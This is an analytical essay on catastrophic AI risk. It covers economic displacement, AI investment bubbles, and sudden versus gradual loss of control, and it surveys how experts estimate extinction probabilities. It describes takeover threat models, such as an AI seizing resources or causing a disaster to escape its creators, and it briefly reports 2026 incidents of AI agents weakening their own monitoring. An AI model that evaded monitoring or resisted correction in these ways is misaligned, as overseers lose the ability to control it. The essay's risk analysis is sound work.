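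Employment data from late 2026 show a weak labour market but no mass displacement. American unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000 in a month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people American employers normally lay off each month. Goldman also estimated that data-centre construction had added 319,000 jobs relative to trend.

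The layoff count is a poor measure of AI's full effect. It misses companies that stop hiring graduates because of AI, and it may include layoffs that companies blame on AI but that really result from having too few customers. Still, displacement large enough to reduce national demand should be visible in the unemployment rate, and so far it isn't.

Earlier machines destroyed many jobs without causing permanent mass unemployment, which gives economists a good reason for optimism about AI. This evidence is less reassuring for software that can spread to every office in a few months, because it comes mostly from changes that took decades. New jobs are also of little help to dismissed workers if AI can soon do those too.

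*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats political instability after mass unemployment as a second-order effect of automation. This instability could lead to a global catastrophe, but only if governments failed to distribute the economy's income while its farms, factories and power stations still worked, which would be more a political failure than a shortage of goods.

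### The investment boom

AI could also cause a financial crisis by earning less than investors expect. Much of the money for data centres and chips depends on forecasts of future profits, and a growing share is borrowed. The Bank of England expected large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) puts AI debt issued in 2026 at about $450 billion, which presumably includes other borrowers and types of loan.

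Some investment in AI is circular, with suppliers funding the customers who buy from them. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then promises to buy $15 billion worth of its chips and borrows the remaining $5 billion. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses its investment and its expected sales, and the lender may not be repaid. Jason Wu of the IMF warned of a "triple whammy" from such deals, as reported in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026).

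Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, examined 14 circular deals made since 2023. Companies had put in about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. Even if all $950 billion went towards those commitments, at least $450 billion would still have to come from customers or new investors. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is for AI.

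If investors lost confidence, the damage could spread in several ways:

- **Spending:** technology companies cancel data centres, so builders and makers of chips and electrical equipment lose orders.
- **Wealth:** households that own shares feel poorer and spend less. Swiss Re Institute's estimate of $10 trillion in lost American wealth, from a 20% fall in share valuations, illustrates this effect.
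- **Credit:** AI companies default on loans, and lenders become more cautious with other borrowers.
- **Forced sales:** investors who bought AI shares with borrowed money sell other assets to repay it, which lowers the prices of those assets too.

AI-related shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026).

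The fall did not become a financial crisis. In late November, the Bank of England found that trouble had spread little between markets and that the British financial system had been resilient. But the test was mild. Some measures of share prices still looked high after the fall, according to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), a Hong Kong report on the Bank's findings, and most of the borrowers had not defaulted. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, also said that AI investment was helping the British economy hold up better than expected, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

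A crash in AI shares would be a financial shock, not a catastrophe caused by the technology. The data centres and models would still work. Investment in railways and internet companies led to similar busts, though neither technology was especially dangerous. The two kinds of risk may even arise under opposite conditions, since a crash becomes more likely if AI turns out to be less useful than investors hope, while loss of control becomes more likely if it turns out to be extremely capable.

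### Sudden and gradual loss of control

People lose control of AI when they can no longer correct or stop systems whose actions have serious consequences. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways this could end in an existential catastrophe.

In a **decisive** catastrophe, a very capable AI system causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual argument for this risk is that a system can be very intelligent and still have almost any goal, and that many different goals give a system reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible kills people because they might turn it off and their bodies contain useful atoms.

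In a similar scenario, attributed to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an AI takes over the Earth's resources to build computers that can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. In both thought experiments, the system plans far ahead and faces no effective limits, so an ambitious goal alone would not be enough to make a system seize resources.

In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until an ordinary shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. These harms include misinformation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks, and job losses from automation. For example, a country where AI had already caused high unemployment and destroyed trust in the news might handle a banking crisis much worse than it would have ten years earlier.

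The accumulative hypothesis fits the economic evidence better because it starts from harms that already exist in some form. It resembles the "boring apocalypses" of Liu and colleagues, but with AI as the source of the weakness. The hypothesis is weak in its final step, because Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how much damage would make a collapse irreversible. Societies also repair themselves between shocks, so the damage won't accumulate if they restore trust, jobs and spare capacity as quickly as AI erodes them.

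Testing a powerful model before its release might prevent a decisive catastrophe but would do little about thousands of separate harms from weaker systems, so the two risks may need different policies. Chin likewise treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Chin counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills several million people or severely disrupts the global order, a far lower threshold than the death of 10% of humanity.

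### Catastrophes by level of capability

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts scenarios by how capable the AI is and by who or what causes the harm, such as a careless programmer, a terrorist or the AI itself. It includes only scenarios that would kill everyone or end civilisation.

| Level | Description | Examples |
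|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | very good in some areas, but unable to improve itself | an accident in critical infrastructure; swarms of armed drones |
| Young AI | somewhat above human level, improving itself and fighting for its survival | an AI causes a disaster in order to escape its creators |
| Mature AI | has taken over the world | a paperclip maximiser; two AIs in a cold war |

Turchin and Denkenberger expect the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs gain global power. In their view, different levels of AI need different defences. Methods for controlling a superintelligent system probably wouldn't help against narrow AI, because narrow AI depends mainly on the people who use it. Even narrow AI could cause a global catastrophe, they argue, if malware using it could affect dangerous equipment worldwide. A few targets might be enough if they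 were nuclear weapons.

The article excludes technological unemployment, but its own table lists "AI-driven unemployment" among the examples for narrow AI. I think the exclusion is right, since even very high unemployment would fall far short of ending civilisation.

The classification is also becoming outdated. Turchin and Denkenberger took their dates from a 2017 survey in which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. The leading models of 2026 write software, do mathematics and give advice, so they are broader than narrow AI, but they still depend on people for computing power and training. So far, AI development has been less clearly divided into stages than the classification suggests.

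### From severe disruption to extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that other writers often combine. In **human extinction**, everyone dies. In **irreversible civilisational collapse**, people may survive but can never restore a viable civilisation. In **permanent disempowerment**, humanity permanently loses its influence over the future, even if people remain alive and prosperous.

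Permanent human disempowerment would be hard to see in economic data because GDP could grow quickly while AI systems made every important decision. The other risks in this section, by contrast, reduce output but leave people able to decide how to respond.

For extinction or collapse, Sienicki and Sienicki set out a chain in which each step needs its own evidence:

1. A dangerous process involving AI has serious effects in the real world.
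2. The effects spread on a large scale.
3. Attempts to stop them fail.
4. Civilisation suffers a catastrophe.
5. Efforts to preserve or rebuild what people need also fail.
6. The result is extinction or permanent collapse.

An AI agent that stopped payments at hundreds of banks would complete the first two steps of the argument, and could complete the third for a few days. Anyone making the argument would still have to explain why banks could not restore their records, why governments could not ration food, and why people in every part of the world would die. Financial collapse, a communications failure or a regional war would not be a sufficient explanation, because people live in very different places and circumstances, and some could adapt to losses that would kill others.

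Sienicki and Sienicki intend this chain of steps as a way to examine arguments and give no probability of extinction. The steps can overlap, and a severe enough event could cause several at once. An engineered pandemic, for instance, might kill the people who would have run the recovery. The chain doesn't apply to disempowerment, which could happen gradually as people handed over authority and then lost any realistic way to take it back.

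### The sceptics' case

Sceptics have several good arguments against the more extreme scenarios. Many of these scenarios depend on abilities that no system has demonstrated. Gaining power might be useful to an AI, but that doesn't mean every capable AI will try to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki make both points, although they take the risks seriously.

Even a very intelligent AI would need factories, materials and electricity to build weapons, and people own and guard these. It might persuade or deceive some of those people, but each additional person involved would make discovery more likely. Governments and companies can also learn from smaller failures, as they have with aircraft and nuclear reactors, and tighten the rules before a larger one occurs.

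Chin cites an argument that researchers should prioritize the risks of more limited software over those of hypothetical superintelligence. Attention and money devoted to preventing an AI takeover are unavailable for other protections, such as backup payment systems.

These arguments are convincing against the claim that catastrophe is inevitable, but less convincing as reasons to ignore the risk. Learning from small failures works only if the failures stay small and people notice them in time, and Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach about three months late. The point about physical power also weakens as companies connect AI to more factories, vehicles and laboratories. Not all of the precautions compete for money, since strict limits on what an agent can do would help against both a faulty payment system and a more capable AI that resisted correction.

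### A model of growth and extinction risk

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) uses a formal model to examine how much risk of AI killing everyone would be worth taking if AI could also make people much richer. The calculations below follow the simplest version of the model in the working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

Society chooses T, the number of years for which it runs an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption per person at a rate g, but carries an extinction risk δ:

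- Consumption per person: c = c₀ × e^(gT)
- Chance that humanity survives: S = e^(−δT)

To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that survivors then enjoy the higher consumption forever. Society chooses T to maximise expected well-being, with the value of being dead set at zero. It should keep running the AI until:

v(c) = g ÷ δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile if the extra consumption, g, exceeds the expected loss of life, δ × v(c). Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6.

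Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year. If v is 6, the highest acceptable risk is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. If the risk is 2%, society should not run the AI. If the risk is 1%, society should run it until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
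|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

The table assumes 10% growth and a 1% annual risk. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being has no upper limit and people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being, which starts at 6 in Jones's units, can never exceed 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore justify an extinction risk of at most 1 in 7, or about 14%, because a 6/7 chance of a well-being of 7 is worth the same as a certain 6.

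How much risk people would accept also depends on their income. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would accept an annual risk of up to 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept less than 0.8%. Poor countries could therefore accept a risk that rich countries consider reckless.

The result changes a great deal if AI also helps people live longer. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, so Jones finds that a large fall in mortality could justify a large existential risk. In a simplified example, people who cared only about their own expected years of life would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death for a technology that doubled their remaining years. People who also cared about future generations might refuse, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

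Jones calls the annual risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", but when γ is 1, raising the risk from 1% to 2% changes the optimal choice from running the AI for 40 years to not running it at all. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which questions matter than for recommending a policy. The simple version has only two outcomes, higher consumption or extinction, so it leaves out recessions and disasters that kill part of humanity. It also omits spending on AI safety.

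Another limitation is the assumption that a single decision-maker chooses when to stop. The commentary *modifying jones ai dilemma model* keeps this assumption but calls it "a big if". In practice, several companies and governments compete to develop AI. If one of five equally advanced companies stopped, it would give up its profits while the other four continued, and the risk to everyone might hardly fall. Each company could therefore have a reason to continue past the point where all five would be better off stopping together.

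## How probabilities are assessed

Jones made up the extinction risks in his model because nobody can measure them directly. Other researchers have published serious estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe, using methods that range from counting past disasters to polling people at a conference. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 such estimates for 13 kinds of hazard. They compared ten methods and rated each informally on four criteria. The ratings for eight of them were:

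| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use by small groups | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from past events | low | low | high | low |
| Fault trees | medium | low | medium | medium |
| Bayesian networks | high/medium | high | low | medium |
| Adapted scientific models | high | high | very low | high |
| One person's opinion | low/medium | very low | high | low |
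| Opinion surveys | medium | low | medium | low |
| Structured expert elicitation | high/medium | medium | low | medium |
| Prediction markets | medium | low | medium | low |

Adapted scientific models get the best ratings, but they work only for hazards that scientists already model in detail, such as asteroids, pandemics and climate change. Nobody has a comparable model of the risks from artificial intelligence or molecular manufacturing. Every source on AI that Beard and colleagues found relied on opinion.

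### Records of past events

The simplest method is to count past events and divide by the number of years. This works well for frequent failures. Submarine cables suffer 150 to 200 faults a year, so an operator can predict next year's repair bill fairly accurately.

The method is much weaker for catastrophes. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 51 catastrophes since 1500. Of these, 11 meet a stricter definition, a rate of about one every 50 years. The recorded rate rises in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better technology should have made rarer. This is probably because older records are incomplete. The strict list also includes events before 1500, for a total of 17. All were wars, famines or epidemics, so the list gives no rate for technological catastrophes.

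A clean record is also less reassuring than it looks. No malware has caused a global catastrophe in the 38 years since the Morris worm of 1988, the first to disrupt much of the internet. If the annual probability p had stayed constant, the chance of 38 quiet years would be:

(1 − p)³⁸

If the annual risk were 7.6%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no such catastrophe since 1988, so the record rules out only risks above 7.6% with 95% confidence. It is also too short to distinguish a risk of 1% from one in a million. The calculation assumes a constant risk, but the risk has surely changed since 1988.

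Near misses can add some information. If an asteroid strike of a certain size has a 0.4% chance each year, there is a 67% chance that none will happen in a century, but astronomers can still count the asteroids that pass close by. A software example is the hidden back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, which an engineer noticed in March 2024 before most of those systems had installed the affected version. Deciding how close such an event came to disaster takes judgement, so including near misses makes the method more informative but less objective.

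The historical record is unavoidably biased as evidence about human extinction, because people can only look back on a history in which they survived. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a reply to Beard and colleagues, points out that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so there are no past data from which to estimate their frequency.

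### Heavy-tailed losses

Analysts can instead use the sizes of smaller losses to estimate the chance of a much larger one. They often assume a power law:

P(loss > x) = (x₀ ÷ x)^α

Here x₀ is the smallest loss in the data and α measures how quickly large losses become rare. A loss ten times as large is 100 times as rare if α is 2, but only about three times as rare if α is 0.5. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed because extreme losses are far more common than in a bell curve.

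The result depends enormously on α, which is hard to estimate from few events. Take four digital failures with published costs above $1 billion: the Jaguar Land Rover attack (about $2.5 billion), the CrowdStrike update ($5.4 billion), the Microsoft outage of 2026 ($7 billion) and NotPetya ($10 billion). The usual estimate of α divides the number of events by the sum of ln(loss ÷ $1 billion), which gives 4 ÷ 6.85, or 0.58. With only four events, the 95% range runs from 0.16 to 1.28. If losses above $1 billion happen every two years, the return period of a loss above $1 trillion is:

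| α | How much rarer than a $1 billion loss | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 3 times | 6 years |
| 0.58 | 55 times | 110 years |
| 1.28 | 6,900 times | 14,000 years |

This sample is tiny, and the four cost estimates don't count the same kinds of loss. A proper insurance database would narrow the range, but even a perfect fit to past losses would describe only the ways digital systems have failed so far. Malware that destroyed transformers in many countries would do a different kind of damage, and its cost might be far from what the curve predicts. A curve of dollar losses also doesn't give the number of deaths.

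The same difficulty affects probability estimates for solar storms, even though researchers have far more measurements of them. According to Beard and colleagues, one researcher compared his estimate for a storm like the Carrington event with another researcher's and could only place the probability "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

### Benchmark return periods

Insurers often choose the probability first and then look for an event to match. European Union rules, for example, require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Coburn and colleagues similarly wanted a scenario with a 1% annual chance for each type of threat on the Cambridge list.

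A common probability benchmark, such as "1 in 100", lets a company compare its exposure to a flood, a strike and a cloud outage without one department picking a mild scenario and another an extreme one. For floods and storms, engineers can use long records to check whether a scenario matches its stated probability. For cyberattacks they mostly can't, so "1 in 100" is only the probability the scenario's designers were aiming for. The probabilities in the Lloyd's payments scenario have this weakness.

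Benchmarks also suggest how often a large company should expect trouble. The 50 or so Cambridge threats, each with a 1% chance of occurring in a given year, imply an average of one event every two years. Whether the threats are independent affects how the events cluster but not this average.

Suppose that 5% of years are "bad years", perhaps because of a major war, and that each threat has a 10% chance of occurring in a bad year and a 0.53% chance in any other year. The overall average is still 1% a year.

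| | Independent threats | With bad years |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of events a year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one in a given year | 39% | 27% |
| Five or more in the same year | once in 6,900 years | once in 35 years |

A company that assumed catastrophes were independent would overestimate how often it faced at least one and badly underestimate how often it faced five at once. The last row matters most for an insurer with enough capital to pay for only two.

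### Fault trees and chains of conditions

When engineers lack a record of whole-system failures, they can often estimate the failure rates of the parts. To build a fault tree, they start from the failure they fear, such as a week without card payments, and work backwards through its possible causes. They join causes with an "or" gate if any one of them is sufficient, and with an "and" gate if all of them must happen together.

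1. The main payment system fails if malware (0.4% a year), a faulty update (0.5%) or a power failure (0.1%) stops it. The chance of at least one is about 1%.
2. Payments stop only if the backup fails too. If it fails 2% of the time, the chance is 1% × 2%, or 0.02% a year, which is once in 5,000 years.

If both systems install the same updates, a faulty update stops both, and the chance of failure rises to 0.5% + (0.5% × 2%) = 0.51%, or about once in 200 years. This is 25 times the estimate that overlooked the shared updates.

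Fault trees therefore suit outages of payment systems and data centres, whose parts engineers know well, but they understate the risk when a branch is missing or two branches share a cause. Bayesian networks handle dependence much better because they replace the gates with conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the backup fails *if* an update has stopped the main system. However, they need a probability for every link, and when evidence is sparse, the modeller's starting assumptions largely determine the result. Beard and colleagues found no study that had applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk.

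For AI, researchers have multiplied the probabilities of a chain of conditions. In an estimate that Hadshar cites in a summary of AI forecasts, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considered whether these conditions would hold by 2070:

- Companies can afford to build AI systems with advanced abilities that plan and understand their own situation (65%).
- They have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
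- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but look attractive anyway (40%).
- Some deployed systems seek power with severe effects, such as more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).

The product is 13.5%. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5%, so he thought a little over a third of these cases would end in one.

Anyone who disagrees with Carlsmith can find the figure they dispute and change it. But small changes accumulate, so raising all four figures by 10 percentage points gives an overall probability of 25%, and lowering them by the same amount gives 6%. The chain also covers only one route to disaster, and excludes cases such as a terrorist using an obedient AI to make a weapon.

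Estimates based on the same chain of events can differ much more than this. Beard and colleagues describe two groups of scientists who estimated the chance that research on altered influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both groups used a chain with only two steps, an infection in the laboratory and a failure to contain it, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

### Errors in the model itself

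Very low probabilities raise a further problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) analysed in *Probing the Improbable*. A model's result is the risk *if the model is right*. The total risk is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | model right) × P(right) + P(catastrophe | model wrong) × P(wrong)

Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model is wrong, and the risk would then be 1%. The total is:

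0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The total probability is about 11 in a million, and 10 of the 11 come from the possibility of error. Refining the model until it gives one in a billion would reduce the total only to about 10 in a million. Asking a second team to build a different model would help more, if the two models were unlikely to share the same mistakes.

Experts can make wrong predictions because they rely on a false assumption. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release energy equivalent to about 6 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, would hardly react.

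The weak point in the argument is the assumed 1% risk of disaster if the model is wrong. If that risk were only 1 in 100,000, the total would be 1.01 in a million and the correction would hardly matter. Sceptics can fairly object that a flaw in a safety calculation doesn't make a disaster likely. The argument is most useful as a limit on confidence, because nobody should accept a figure of one in a billion from a model that has even a small chance of containing a serious mistake. It makes little difference to estimates of 5% or 10%, where errors in the experts' judgement are a much larger concern.

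### Surveys of experts

In July 2008, researchers at Oxford handed out an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risk. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report the median answers for disasters before 2100:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
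| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All causes | not asked | not asked | 19% |

The participants evidently thought that a superintelligent AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. They were also far more worried about nanotechnology than most researchers are now.

These figures are still among the most quoted in the field, although Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat them with caution. People who attend a conference on catastrophic risk probably worry about it more than other experts do. The respondents may also have discussed the questions with each other, and averaging opinions works best when people form them independently.

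Medians have a mathematical drawback too. Suppose three experts estimate the chance of superintelligent AI and the chance that it would then cause extinction:

| | Superintelligent AI | Extinction if it arrives | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Expert B | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Expert C | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 2% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 5%, but multiplying each expert's two estimates and then taking the median gives 2%. Multiplying survey medians can therefore give a result that none of the experts believes.

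In the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks with infinite impact* (2015), Pamlin and Armstrong estimate the chance that each risk on their list will end civilisation for good within 100 years. They gave 0–10% for AI and 0.01% for nanotechnology. The nanotechnology figure is hundreds of times lower than the 2008 survey's, although it covers permanent collapse as well as extinction. Beard and colleagues criticise the lack of a transparent method behind these probabilities.

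More structured methods include the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. His method is poorly suited to estimating the risk of human extinction, because no test question closely resembles that problem.

A skilled interviewer can also affect the answers experts give. When David Manheim asked infectious-disease specialists about a natural disease that killed a billion people, they tended to say it could not happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why not, then had them describe the properties such a disease would need, and most of them arrived at fairly similar views. They still refused to let him quote them because they feared for their reputations.

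Prediction markets, where people bet on events, reward accuracy with money. They have worked well for elections and some scientific questions, but they can't reward a correct prediction of human extinction because no one would be alive to collect the winnings.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most ambitious attempt so far to assess these probabilities was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular hazards, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants made their own forecasts, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers.

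The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting other participants' forecasts. This encourages them to consider opposing views, but someone can score well by predicting the group's forecasts even if those forecasts are wrong.

Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI. In these forecasts, a "catastrophe" kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

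| AI causes | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100, while superforecasters gave 9%. Their estimates for extinction were 6% and 1%, respectively. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

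Participants who gave low estimates for AI argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by reaching them. Others replied that an AI might have many ways to do it and would need to succeed only once. Four months of such exchanges, with prizes for persuasive arguments, changed few minds, as the peer-reviewed account *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) confirms.

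The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to expertise. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 30 experts who answered the AI questions may therefore be unusually worried, and their 12% estimate is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think.

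The wording of a question can affect estimates more than the choice of respondents. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 10 million", instead of percentages. Nobody yet knows how much this affects specialists. Superforecasters should be less prone to it because they regularly use probabilities, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI.

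### The RAND assessment

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote for the US government, gives probabilities only where its researchers considered them feasible. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act had specified six hazards:

- **Asteroids and comets:** an object 3 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 10 million years.
- **Supervolcanoes:** one erupts about once in 15,000 years.
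- **Climate change:** warming above 4°C has an estimated probability below 1%.
- **Nuclear war:** published estimates for this century range from negligible to above 80%.
- **Pandemics:** no overall figure, and little evidence on laboratory accidents or engineered diseases.
- **AI:** no figure.

Willis and colleagues call the risk from AI "deeply uncertain", meaning that analysts cannot agree on which model to use, what probabilities to put into it or how to value the outcomes. They cite surveys of AI researchers, but treat the answers as evidence of what researchers think, not of how large the risk is. In the largest survey, from 2022, 559 machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 5% that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", for example human extinction. The median was also 5% in an identical survey in 2016, and 2% in a similar one in 2019.

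They did not make probabilities central because the evidence is so sparse that they would have little confidence in any figure for AI, even one from structured elicitation. They also thought that ranking such different hazards by a single number would hide more than it revealed. Instead, they described how each catastrophe might unfold and where people could intervene.

Beard and colleagues disagree on both points. They want more structured elicitation, and they argue that governments need numbers to set priorities. Their case is stronger when money is limited, because an official dividing a budget between asteroids and AI will compare the two risks anyway, and a written estimate at least lets others challenge the comparison. RAND's approach is safer when readers are likely to forget the uncertainty and remember only the number.

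RAND did make some judgements of likelihood. Willis and colleagues found no compelling evidence that AI could take control from humanity within 30 years. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents weakened their own monitoring, fall far short of a takeover, but they are the sort of evidence that was missing in 2024, when RAND made that assessment.

### Estimates by class of hazard

The estimates for extinction or similar outcomes are very unevenly spread. The table also includes an estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord's term "existential catastrophe" includes any permanent destruction of humanity's potential.

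| Hazard | Source | Outcome | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | extinction | 2100 | 5% |
| AI | Global Challenges Foundation, 2015 | extinction or permanent collapse | 100 years | 0–10% |
| AI | Ord, 2020 | existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% |
| AI | machine-learning researchers, 2022 | "extremely bad" effect | none given | 5% |
| AI | tournament experts, 2022 | extinction | 2100 | 3% |
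| AI | tournament superforecasters, 2022 | extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | extinction | 2100 | 5% |
| Nanotechnology accident | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | extinction | 2100 | 0.5% |
| Nanotechnology | Global Challenges Foundation, 2015 | extinction or permanent collapse | 100 years | 0.01% |
| Malware | none of these sources | | | |
| Internet failure | none of these sources | | | |

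There are almost no probability estimates for malware or internet failure at this scale. The available figures are for financial losses, such as Dragos's estimate of a 0.4% annual chance that attacks on industrial equipment will cause $329.5 billion in losses in a year. Snodin's 2022 figures for nanotechnology are newer than those in the table, but they cover whether and when the technology will arrive, not how many people it might kill.

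A risk that nobody has estimated may still be large. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, disease and natural causes add up to about 0.47%, but their median for all causes was 1%. Some of the difference arises because the sum of medians needn't equal the median of the total, but part of it may reflect hazards that nobody asked them about.

Newer forecasts mainly affect the figures for AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. After the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had raised their estimate of the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when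 they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, and experts had raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The two definitions of AI differ, but if the newer dates are roughly right, the higher figures are more relevant.

Some specialists are far more alarmed. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). A takeover would not necessarily cause extinction, and "high" could mean 10% or 60%, but his view is still very hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' one-in-a-million chance of extinction by 2030.

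### Forecasters' records

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. Individually, however, they did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

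Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups expected much faster progress than occurred in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the mistake.

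Benjamin Todd reached a similar conclusion in October 2026, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scores 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

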